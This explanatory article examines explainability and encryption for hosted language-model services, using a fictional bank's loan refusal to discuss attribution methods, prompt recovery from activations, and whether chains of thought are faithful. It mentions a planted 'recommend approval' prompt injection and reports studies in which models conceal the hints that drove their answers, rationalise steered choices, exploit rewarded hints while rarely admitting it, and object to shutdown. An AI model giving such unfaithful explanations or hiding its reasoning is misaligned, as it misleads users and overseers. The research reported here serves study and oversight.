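# Explainable AI and Encryption for Transparent and Secure Generative AI Services

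## How a generative AI service answers a request, and who can see it

A generative AI service produces text, images or other content in response to requests sent over the internet. Most services that produce text run a large language model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that a company has set by training the model on very large collections of text. The model normally runs on the provider's machines, so the user's data travels there and the answer travels back. Explainable AI is the study of methods for showing why a model produced a particular output. Encryption turns data into a form that only the holder of a secret can read. It is part of cryptography, which also includes ways to check where data came from and whether anyone has altered it.

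A fictional bank uses such a service to screen loan applications. When a customer asks to borrow €12,000, the bank sends a hosted model her last three payslips and a year of her account history, which includes payments to a clinic and to a trade union. The model recommends refusing the loan and drafts the letter. The reason given in the letter is that her income is too low for the repayments. She cannot tell whether that was the real reason or who has seen her clinic payments.

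### From text to tokens and back

A language model works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 50,257 entries. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives the example of the word "induction", which is number 14355 in that vocabulary. Newer vocabularies are larger. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 201,088 entries for two OpenAI models whose weights anyone can download.

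The model then looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector at any point in this process is called an activation. The model gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers, and each activation has 2,880 numbers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's vector separately, as *FailSafe* (2025) describes. Attention can connect the words "net pay" on a payslip with the figure beside them.

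The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to obtain a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ (*SLIM*, 2026). It compares the current token's query with the key of each token $j$ that it may attend to, and gives token $j$ a weight proportional to $e^{q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}$, where $d$ is the length of the key. The result is the weighted sum of the values. These keys are unrelated to cryptographic keys.

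After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a score $z_i$ for every entry in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose the draft has reached the words "the bank should" and only two continuations have scores high enough to matter: "refuse" with 2 and "approve" with 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. At 0.5, they are 88% and 12%. The service draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It repeats this until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

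The draw has an awkward consequence for the customer: the same payslips could yield a refusal today and an approval tomorrow. Alt, Ibisch and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI Models*, a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, warn in its 2025 version that many models' outputs are not reproducible for this reason, and that the opacity of the models' internal workings makes outputs harder still to trace. So a complete account of the refusal would have to cover why "refuse" had a probability of 73%, and also admit that chance settled the rest. (An operator can remove most of the chance by always taking the likeliest token, though that does nothing about the opacity.)

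Producing one letter takes a large amount of computation. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests that one hosting platform handled over twelve months. Its totals imply an average of about 5,850 input tokens and 412 output tokens per request. If gpt-oss-120b processed an input of that length, the input alone would produce roughly 600 million numbers, counting one activation vector per token per layer. That model is not big by current standards. It has 116.8 billion weights and uses 5.1 billion of them for any one token, because each layer routes the token to 4 of 128 blocks. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese developer, reports that its DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, uses 49 billion of them per token, and has room for a million tokens of context.

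### The parts around the model

The model usually receives more than what the user typed. The bank's software puts a system prompt in front of it, which is a standing instruction such as "assess this application under our lending rules and draft a polite letter". The software may also search the bank's files and add the relevant pages of the lending policy, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. OpenAI trains the gpt-oss models to resolve conflicts between these sources by giving priority to system messages, then developer messages, then user messages, and finally the results of tools such as web search.

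However, the ranking is only a tendency that the model learned in training. All the sources reach the model as one sequence of tokens, with no enforced separation between them. Alt and colleagues describe language models as treating all input the same way, without distinguishing instructions from other text. If an applicant hid the sentence "recommend approval" in a payslip file, the model might act on it.

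A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its final answer. The gpt-oss format puts the two in separate channels, so an operator can show the user the answer and withhold the reasoning. Many services also run safety filters, which are separate programs that check the prompt or the answer and can block it. OpenAI notes that outside developers may need to add their own safeguards to reproduce the protections in its hosted products, since the downloadable weights do not include them. Filters matter for explanation as well as safety, because if one removed a sentence from the customer's letter, studying the model would not reveal why the sentence was missing.

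The request records that Nixon and colleagues released include an anonymised user number, the model, the start and end times, the token counts and the machine that did the work. They contain no prompt text, but anyone who could match a user number to the bank would learn when it processed applications and roughly how long each file was. Whether a service also keeps the text depends on its terms. Alt and colleagues list the risk that the operating company may look at inputs and train later models on them.

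A less obvious record is the model's working memory, called the KV cache. It stores the attention keys and values of all earlier tokens so that the service doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. *Tutti* (2026) explains that a service can keep the cache after the answer is complete and reuse it for any later request that begins with the same text, which cuts the cost per token by up to about 90%. This saving is attractive for the bank because all its requests open with the same instructions and lending rules. DeepSeek keeps such caches on disk.

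Evidence suggests that a thief could use these stored numbers to recover a user's prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, for standard designs and training methods, two different prompts almost surely lead to different activations. They also wrote a program that recovers a prompt from its activations. It guesses the first token, computes the resulting activation and compares it with the recorded one, repeating this until the two match. It then moves on to the second token. On GPT-2 Small, the program recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error, in 28 seconds on average. It was equally accurate on 50 ten-token prompts with compressed versions of two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

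This result is limited because the attacker needs the model's weights and the activations at every position of some layer, and because the longest prompts in the timing tests had 200 tokens, far fewer than a year of account history. But the maximum number of guesses grows only in proportion to the prompt's length, and a provider's own engineers could have both the weights and the activations. A later study, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), also treats the remaining problem as how to compute the prompt efficiently, since each set of activations matches only one prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues call activations "the prompt in disguise" and argue that data-protection duties should apply to them as they do to the text. On the present evidence that seems right, and a provider's promise to delete prompts protects users less if it keeps the cache.

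### What each party asks

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, distinguishes the owner of the model, the owner of the data and the provider of the computers. Each wants protection from the other two. In the loan case, the bank supplies the data, and one company may own both the model and the computers. The scheme has no separate role for the person the data describes or for the regulator.

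The customer asks why the bank refused her and who has read her account history. The bank needs the same answers because it is accountable for the decision, and it also needs to know whether the recommendation came from the model it tested and pays for. The provider wants to answer everyone's questions without revealing the model's weights, which are a trade secret. A year later, a regulator asks the same questions and wants evidence that does not depend on trusting the bank or the provider.

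A provider can save money by answering requests with a smaller model than the one it promised. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes a provider that advertises a model with 70 billion weights but answers with an 8-billion-weight model from the same family. The provider can also do this for only a fraction of requests, and *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that such partial substitution cannot be detected from any single response. Substitution is hard for outsiders to detect. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), they typically have a fixed interface and must check afterward, with no control over the sampling or the provider's internal logs.

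### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is any account of why a model produced an output. It might be a score for each part of the input, a piece of text, or a description of the internal computation. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it matches the computation that produced the output.

The letter to the customer is plausible, since banks do refuse people whose income is too low. But suppose someone reruns the request with her salary raised by a fifth, and the model still recommends refusal. When only the clinic payments are deleted and everything else is unchanged, it recommends approval. Then the clinic payments caused the refusal, and the letter is unfaithful. Conversely, a printout of 600 million activations would be faithful in a sense, but nobody would find it convincing or even readable.

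Plausible but unfaithful explanations do the most harm when people act on them. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who accepts a model's explanation without checking it and chooses the wrong treatment. It also argues that explanations language models write about themselves are plausible by default. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) holds that the right balance between faithfulness and plausibility depends on the application. A homework helper may not need both, but a refused borrower needs a reason that she can understand and that is true. If she is wrongly told that her income was too low, she could spend a year raising it to no purpose.

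Plausibility is easy to measure by asking people. Faithfulness is much harder to measure because nobody can observe the model's reasons directly and compare them with the explanation. Researchers use indirect tests, such as deleting part of the input, as above. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, reports that conclusions about faithfulness can vary across tasks and models, and calls faithfulness an open validation problem. In research on hallucination, a "faithful" text is instead one that agrees with its source. A letter that misquoted the customer's salary would be unfaithful in this second sense, even if it gave the real reason.

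### Encryption in transit, in storage and in use

A cryptographic key is a long, secret, unpredictable number. An encryption algorithm uses it to scramble data, and anyone without the right key should need an impossible amount of computing to unscramble the data. In some schemes, the sender and receiver share one key. In public-key schemes, anyone can encrypt with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt.

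A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file. If one digit on a payslip changes, so does the fingerprint, and finding two files with the same fingerprint should be infeasible. A hash does not reliably hide a file's contents, because somebody who suspects that a file contains only the salary "€2,400" can hash that guess and compare the two hashes. A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes from a document, usually from its hash, and that anyone can check with the public key. A signature on the refusal letter would show who signed it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the reason in the letter is true.

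Each of these tools protects against a particular attacker. A threat model is a description of who that attacker is, what they can already see or control, and which parts of the system must be trusted. In a mild threat model, the attacker is an eavesdropper on the network. Pattern Labs and Anthropic use a severe one, in which the attacker controls every machine and network outside the protected hardware and each party treats the others as possible attackers.

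Whether encryption protects the customer's data depends on the threat model. Encryption in transit protects data sent from the bank to the provider, usually with TLS, the protocol that also secures web browsing. Encryption in storage protects files on disk, but the provider often holds the key. Ordinary computation needs unencrypted data, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that running the model requires full access to the inputs, outputs and weights. The provider therefore usually decrypts the payslips on arrival. TLS stops eavesdroppers from reading them in transit, but the provider's staff or an intruder on its servers may still be able to read everything. Encryption in use aims to prevent this by protecting data during computation.

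Encryption hides data but does not explain decisions. Even if the bank and the provider encrypted every step perfectly, the customer would know no more about why she was refused the loan. An explanation can expose data, since an honest account of the refusal would reveal the clinic payments to everyone who read it. Answering the customer's questions and the bank's questions therefore requires different kinds of tools.

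| Question | Who asks | Kind of tool that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model recommend refusal? | Customer, bank, regulator | Attribution, which assigns shares of responsibility to parts of the prompt, retrieved documents or training data; analysis of activations; the model's own written explanation, if tests support its faithfulness |
| Did the promised model produce the answer? | Bank, regulator | Statistical tests on the answers; remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the software it runs; a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct and reveals nothing else |
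| Who could read the payslips on the way or on disk? | Customer, bank, regulator | Encryption in transit and in storage, together with a record of who holds the keys |
| Who could read them while the model was running? | Customer, bank, regulator | An enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a machine that its operator is not supposed to be able to read; methods for computing on data that stay encrypted |
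| Has anyone altered the letter or the records since? | Customer, bank, regulator | Hashes and digital signatures |

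## Tracing an answer to the prompt, the documents and the training data

The refusal letter gives the customer's income as the reason. Attribution can test whether income or something else in her file drove the recommendation. It uses experiments or calculus, so it doesn't rely on the model's stated reasons.

### Removing parts of the input

The simplest experiment is to delete one fact and record how far the probability of refusal falls. This example ignores the clinic payments for now and assumes that two facts count against the customer, a low income and a missed payment. The model recommends refusal with probability 0.90 when the file contains both facts, 0.35 when it contains only the low income, 0.50 when it contains only the missed payment, and 0.20 when it contains neither.

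Deleting the low income therefore lowers the probability by 0.40, and deleting the missed payment lowers it by 0.55. These drops add up to 0.95, although the two facts together raised the probability by only 0.70. The sum is too high because the facts reinforce each other, and deleting them one at a time counts the extra 0.25 from their combination twice.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, counts it once. Lundberg and Lee (2017) popularised it for machine learning under the name SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The method adds the facts to an empty file one by one, in every possible order, and averages what each fact contributes:

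| Order | Low income adds | Missed payment adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15 | 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 |
| Missed payment first | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 |
| Average | 0.275 | 0.425 |

The shares sum to 0.70, which equals the rise from 0.20 to 0.90. By these shares, the missed payment mattered more than the income, but it does not appear in the letter.

For $n$ facts, the share of fact $i$ is

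$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all the facts and $v(S)$ is the probability of refusal when the file contains only the facts in $S$. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly those facts come before $i$.

Computing the sum exactly takes many runs, because each fact can be in or out and $v$ is needed for all $2^n$ combinations: 4 for two facts, 1,048,576 for twenty, and about $3\times10^{29}$ for a document of 98 sentences. Practitioners sample random orders instead. In the loan example, income's contribution in a single order is either 0.15 or 0.40, so the average over $m$ random orders has a standard error of $0.125/\sqrt{m}$, or 0.0125 after 100 orders. Halving that error takes four times as many orders. For the 98 sentences, 100 orders would require 9,702 runs.

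Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, a related method that needs less computation, in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). LIME makes many random deletions, records the model's output for each, and fits a straight-line formula to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original. The formula's coefficients are the scores. If the four loan files get equal weight, the coefficients are 0.275 and 0.425, the same as the Shapley values, though the two methods generally give different scores when there are more facts. The formula predicts 0.84 for the full file instead of 0.90, because a plain sum leaves out how the two facts reinforce each other.

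All of these methods depend on what "removing" a fact means. The bank could delete the line about the missed payment or replace it with a payment made on time, and the model might give a different probability for each version. The starting value of 0.20 comes from an empty file, which no bank would send, so it may partly reflect how the model handles incomplete applications.

### Gradients and attention

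Anyone who has the model's weights can replace some of this experimenting with calculus. A gradient measures how much the output changes when an input changes very slightly. On its own it can mislead: once the model is nearly certain of refusal, small changes hardly matter, even to the fact that made it certain. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deal with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$:

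$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

To apply this to the loan, let $a$ and $b$ run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present) for the low income and the missed payment. The function $F=0.20+0.15a+0.30b+0.25ab$ matches all four probabilities. Its gradient with respect to $a$ is $0.15+0.25b$, which averages 0.275 along the path, and the same calculation for $b$ gives 0.425. A real network is more complex, and its integrated gradients will usually differ from its Shapley values. The integrated gradients still add up to the difference between the output for the file and the output for the baseline.

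Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps along the path were enough in practice. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network to compute the gradient. Text has no halfway point between no word and "refuse", so the path must run through the space of the model's token vectors, where most points along it don't correspond to any word.

Researchers disagree about whether attention weights, which the model already computes, show which words it used. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged this use of the weights. They found that in text classifiers smaller than today's language models, attention weights often correlated poorly with gradient-based scores, and very different weights could produce nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that a second possible explanation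 doesn't make the first one false. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately from the rest of the model, although the two are trained together.

Both sides have a point, but the objection matters more for a large model because every layer moves information between tokens. A high weight on the word "clinic" in layer 20 may reflect something that came from elsewhere in the file. In a test on newer models, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, averaged attention weights over all layers and compared the resulting scores with the effects of deletion. The scores did nearly as well as their own method on Llama-3-8B and quite poorly on Phi-3-mini. Someone who relies on attention would first need to run the deletion test to find out whether attention scores are reliable for their model.

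### From one word to a whole letter

So far the output has been a single recommendation, but a letter has hundreds of tokens. The probability of the exact letter is the product of all their probabilities, so a deletion can lower it a lot just by making the model more likely to write "unfortunately" than "regrettably".

Cohen-Wang and colleagues score one statement at a time. They hold the earlier part of the letter fixed and measure how deleting parts of the file changes the probability of the statement's words. For the sentence "your income is too low", this would probably correctly identify the payslips as the source of the figure, but it wouldn't show that income caused the refusal. To show that, the bank must attribute the recommendation itself, preferably before the model has written any reasons that could influence it.

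The size of the pieces matters too. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) defines explainability relative to an audience. Scores for each of 5,850 tokens might help an engineer, but the customer needs something like "the missed payment in March".

ContextCite normally splits the context into sentences. It deletes about half of them at random, has the model compute the probability $p$ of the original statement, and repeats this with other random deletions. It then fits a linear formula to the results, much as LIME does. The formula predicts the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because a linear formula for $p$ itself could give values below 0 or above 1. A penalty pushes most coefficients to zero, since only a handful of sentences usually matter for any one statement. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

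Such scores can be tested by checking whether they predict the effects of further deletions. ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat attention, gradients, text similarity and single deletions on up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections of questions and news articles. It also ranked a planted instruction as the most influential sentence in more than 95% of cases. It should therefore have a good chance of finding an instruction such as "recommend approval" hidden in a payslip, provided the model followed it.

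Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that caused a model's statement from sources that merely support it. The citations that many commercial assistants show are at best evidence of support. If an assistant cites page 12 of the lending policy, that page may agree with the answer even though the model never used it.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation that attribution requires. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) use earlier results to choose each deletion and report up to 30% fewer runs at equal or better quality. *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (2025) describes a system that gives each retrieved document its own token. While the model writes, the system reads the scores for those tokens and combines them into an attribution for each statement.

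### Facts the model had already learned

The bank's lending policy may require the model to refuse anyone with a recent missed payment. If the model learned the same rule in training, deleting the policy page doesn't change the answer, so the page scores zero. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested how much this matters. They fine-tuned three models of 8 to 32 billion weights on documents about cybersecurity, then asked questions with a context of six passages, three from documents in the fine-tuning data and three from other documents. They compared ContextCite with TokenShapley, AttriBoT and TracLLM.

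Fine-tuning a model on some of the material changed the rankings. Agreement between the scores before and after was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. Trinh and colleagues also adapted the methods to label each passage as new to the model or already learned. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

They regard the shifting scores as unfaithful, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its credit. Whether that is right depends on what the score is meant to measure. If the model would have refused even without the policy page, zero accurately measures the page's effect, but it doesn't mean the page is irrelevant. The bank wants to know both whether the page supports the answer and whether it changed the answer, and a single score cannot show these separately.

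Repetition within the file causes a similar problem. With the largest model, the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest were enough to recover the whole benefit of the context. Removing those three lost only 44% of it, since the remaining passages carried much of the same information. If the customer's missed payment appears in both her bank statement and her credit report, deleting either one may have no effect at all. (The experiment used multiple-choice questions and knowledge added by fine-tuning, so the figures may differ for facts that a model picked up in its original training.)

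### Do the scores describe the model?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced an image classifier's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroys everything the model has learned, so an explanation of it should change beyond recognition. Plain gradients did change, but some popular methods still produced nearly the same picture, which suggests they were tracing the edges in the image. Yona and Greenfeld defended the methods in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), arguing that the choice of images accounted for part of the result, since on some tasks the important pixels and the visible edges coincide. The check can therefore give reason to suspect a method, but passing it rules out only one kind of error.

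Methods also disagree. Krishna and colleagues, in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), found that common methods often ranked the same inputs differently, and that practitioners settled such conflicts by habit or personal preference. Newer methods disagree too. Trinh and colleagues measured how well each method's scores predicted the effects of random deletions on Llama-3-8B. On one set of questions, the rank correlation was 0.87 for ContextCite and 0.12 for TokenShapley. They add that this test favours ContextCite because it fits its formula to random deletions. When they scored the methods by correct answers and stable rankings, other methods sometimes did better.

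Some disagreement between explanation methods is harmless. In the loan example, low income scores 0.40 by single deletion and 0.275 by Shapley value. Both figures are right, because the first is the effect of removing low income from this file and the second is its average effect over all the orders in which factors can be added. It is misleading, though, to report either one as "the importance of income". Theorems also show that no method can have certain desirable properties all at once. And because LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial inputs, a dishonest owner can hide what drives its real decisions by building it to behave differently on those inputs.

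The bank can still test an attribution directly. If the attribution identifies the missed payment as the most important factor, the bank can delete it from the file and see whether the recommendation changes.

### Tracing an answer to the training data

The refusal might owe less to the customer's file than to the model's training, for instance to thousands of forum posts about borrowers who lied. Retraining the model without those posts would settle the matter, but nobody can afford to retrain a large model for every question. Influence functions estimate the result instead:

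$$I(z,z')=\nabla L(z')^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here $z$ is a training text, $z'$ is the answer, and $L$ is the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts a text badly. The gradient $\nabla L$ shows how the loss changes with each of the model's weights. Roughly, a training text scores high if learning from it moved the weights in a direction that also made the answer more likely. The Hessian matrix $H$ corrects for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. For gpt-oss-120b it would have more than $10^{22}$ entries, so every practical method approximates it.

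In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues scaled the technique up to models with 52 billion weights. In one of their test answers, an assistant objected to being shut down. For a small model, the most influential texts only shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the top text was a scene from a novel in which the ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. They also found that influence fell almost to zero when the key phrases in a training text appeared in the opposite order. They searched only part of the training data and left out the effects of fine-tuning. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) describes a search over all 365 million passages used to train a model with 8 billion weights.

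A novel can be a plausible source for an answer without being its cause. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested the technique by training small GPT-2-type models on a full corpus and again on a version without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or stated a particular fact. If only the model trained on the full corpus learned the pattern or fact, the removed sentences had presumably taught it, and a good method should rank them near the top. For one pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences were of the right kind. For reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself", the figure was 30%, while an ordinary keyword search found them perfectly. For facts, it was at most 35%.

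Tracing is difficult partly because some correct answers have no short list of source documents. When Sindlinger and colleagues deleted the relevant sentences from Wikipedia, the share of well-documented facts that a model got right fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Many of the correct answers must therefore have come from elsewhere, such as a good guess based on which names are common. The models were small and the researchers trained each only once, but nothing suggests that the problem disappears at scale.

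Attribution methods also differ widely in which documents they rank as important. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares twelve methods on 35 fine-tuned models, testing whether one method's scores can predict which of two documents another would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was reliably above 75% only between methods of the same kind, such as two that use gradients. Between different kinds, it passed 65% only when word overlap was paired with general text similarity. Schoenegger and Roth warn that a dishonest party could choose whichever method supports its claim. This is a danger in copyright disputes, where each side might present its own ranking.

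*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data. Checking the scores by retraining also takes a lot of computation, about 5,700 GPU-hours for *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026). In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) call data attribution "a fundamental open problem". They briefly train the model towards and away from a generated answer and look for the training texts whose loss changes most.

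Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) give the best reply to the sceptics in *MAGIC*. They argue that the idea is sound and that the poor results come from the approximations, so they compute influence exactly by working backward through every step of training. When they dropped random 1% samples of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion weights, their predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the true losses, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. The method requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, with the starting weights and the order of the data held fixed. The result is also for fine-tuning, which is far smaller than the original training, where most general knowledge comes from.

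OLMoTrace searches a model's training data for text that matches its answer, without trying to establish what caused the answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built it for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. It finds the longest passages of an answer that occur word for word in the training data, keeps the most unusual ones, and shows up to ten documents for each. A sorted index lets it search 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds per answer.

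Liu and colleagues state that a match is neither a cause of the answer nor evidence for it. If the refusal letter contains "we regret to inform you", OLMoTrace would find many documents with that phrase, none of which explains the refusal. Its exact matching can also miss a true source after light editing. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test in which renaming the variables in code broke up the matches, so that for passages longer than 15 tokens the original often no longer ranked first. Exact matching is still useful for showing that a model has copied something, which is often what a publisher wants to know.

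### What the bank can run for itself

The bank can only change what it sends to the model and read what comes back, which limits the methods it can use. The customer can do neither and has to rely on the bank.

| Method | What it requires | Possible through an API? |
|---|---|---|
| Single deletions, LIME, sampled Shapley values, ContextCite | Editable input, and either probabilities or many repeated answers | Yes |
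| Integrated gradients | The model's weights | No |
| Attention weights | The model's internal numbers during the run | No |
| Influence functions | The weights and the training data | No |
| OLMoTrace | An index of the full training data | Only if the provider offers it |

Pan and colleagues say their method suits models behind an API because it needs only token probabilities. But scoring an existing letter requires the probabilities of its exact words, and some interfaces may report probabilities only for text the model has just written, or not at all. The bank also can't delete hidden instructions that the provider adds.

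Without probabilities, the bank can ask for a one-word recommendation many times and count the refusals. With 100 answers for each of the four versions of the loan file, or 400 calls, the Shapley shares of 0.275 and 0.425 would each have a standard error of about 0.04. The difference of 0.15 between them would have a standard error of about 0.07, which is barely enough to tell which fact mattered more. Halving these errors would require 1,600 calls to the same model, and the provider could switch models partway through.

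The provider could run every method in the table, but without a proof that it had computed the results correctly, the bank would have to trust them. The results can also leak private information, since a training document that explains one customer's refusal may contain someone else's personal data.

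## Explanations the model writes itself

The easiest way to find out why the model recommended refusal is to ask it. It will nearly always give a reason in clear prose, and the bank needs neither the weights nor hundreds of extra runs. The refusal letter already contains such a reason. How much the bank can learn from that reason depends partly on when the model wrote it.

### Before the recommendation and after it

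If the model outputs "refuse" and then drafts the letter, the written reason can't affect the recommendation. The model writes that reason by choosing likely next words, and "your income is too low" is likely in a refusal letter whatever caused the refusal. The reason may still be true, since the model can draw on its earlier activations while it writes.

A chain of thought comes before the recommendation and can contain part of the reasoning that produces it. Information moves only upward through the model's layers. When gpt-oss-120b processes a token, a result from layer 30 can reach layer 31, for that token and for later ones, but it can't go back to layer 5. Without written text, no series of dependent steps can be longer than the model's 36 layers. Each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer and starts another pass. If the chain contains "net pay €2,100, fixed costs €1,750,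 leaves €350", the next steps can start from the €350. A chain of 1,000 tokens allows up to 36,000 layers of dependent computation. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude from this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps must pass through the text at some point.

A model's written chain of reasoning may not always help it reach its answer. Researchers can check this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the model's answer from its activations. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares how quickly a probe's accuracy rises during the chain with how quickly a reader of the text could name the answer. A gap of zero means the two rise together. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.012 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.417 on MMLU, a broader and easier set of exam questions. On the easier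 questions, the model wrote much of the chain after the answer was already present in its activations.

Other experiments changed models' choices by altering their internal activations. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they pushed the activations toward the opposite choice, the behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the model often rationalised the new choice in its chain of thought. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports similar results for question answering. After researchers steered models to wrong answers, some chains contained invented premises and others reached conclusions that didn't follow. So a chain of thought can also be an after-the-fact justification, even though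 it appears before the answer.

### The hint test

Nobody can observe a model's true reason for an answer, so researchers test its explanations by supplying a reason themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

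*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach of adding cues to a model's input and checking whether its explanations mention them. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the cues included a supposed expert's opinion and examples in which the right answer was always in the same position. The cues shifted the models' answers systematically, but the step-by-step explanations didn't mention them.

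In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that a chain is complete. The team also trained models with rewards for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that they often wrote false arguments for the option they had picked.

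Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each chain acknowledged the hint as a basis for the answer:

| What the hint claimed | Chains that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
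| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question give this option as the answer key | 69.9% |
| The automated grading system expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone got this option from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The remaining hint, which moved the wrong option to the top of the list, changed too few answers for a useful comparison. Over all cases, the rate was 69.7%. By model, it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for a version of DeepSeek-V3.2, with gpt-oss-120b at 84.9%. The rate was almost unrelated to model size.

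It is unclear whether disclosure has improved since 2025. Young measured a disclosure rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Anthropic's figure for nominally the same model. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge may have been more lenient, and the hosted model may have changed. A second method of judging the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6% overall. With this much variation from wording and judging, a disclosure rate reflects the experiment at least as much as the model.

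Young's comparison of the chain with the final answer matters more for a refusal letter. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. That may be too strong, because a final answer to a multiple-choice question can be too short to include reasons. But even if brevity explains the gap, a customer who receives only the final text would still miss reasons that appear in the chain.

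The subject of the hint also seems to matter. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. Neither rate is a safe guide to how often a model would acknowledge a clinic payment.

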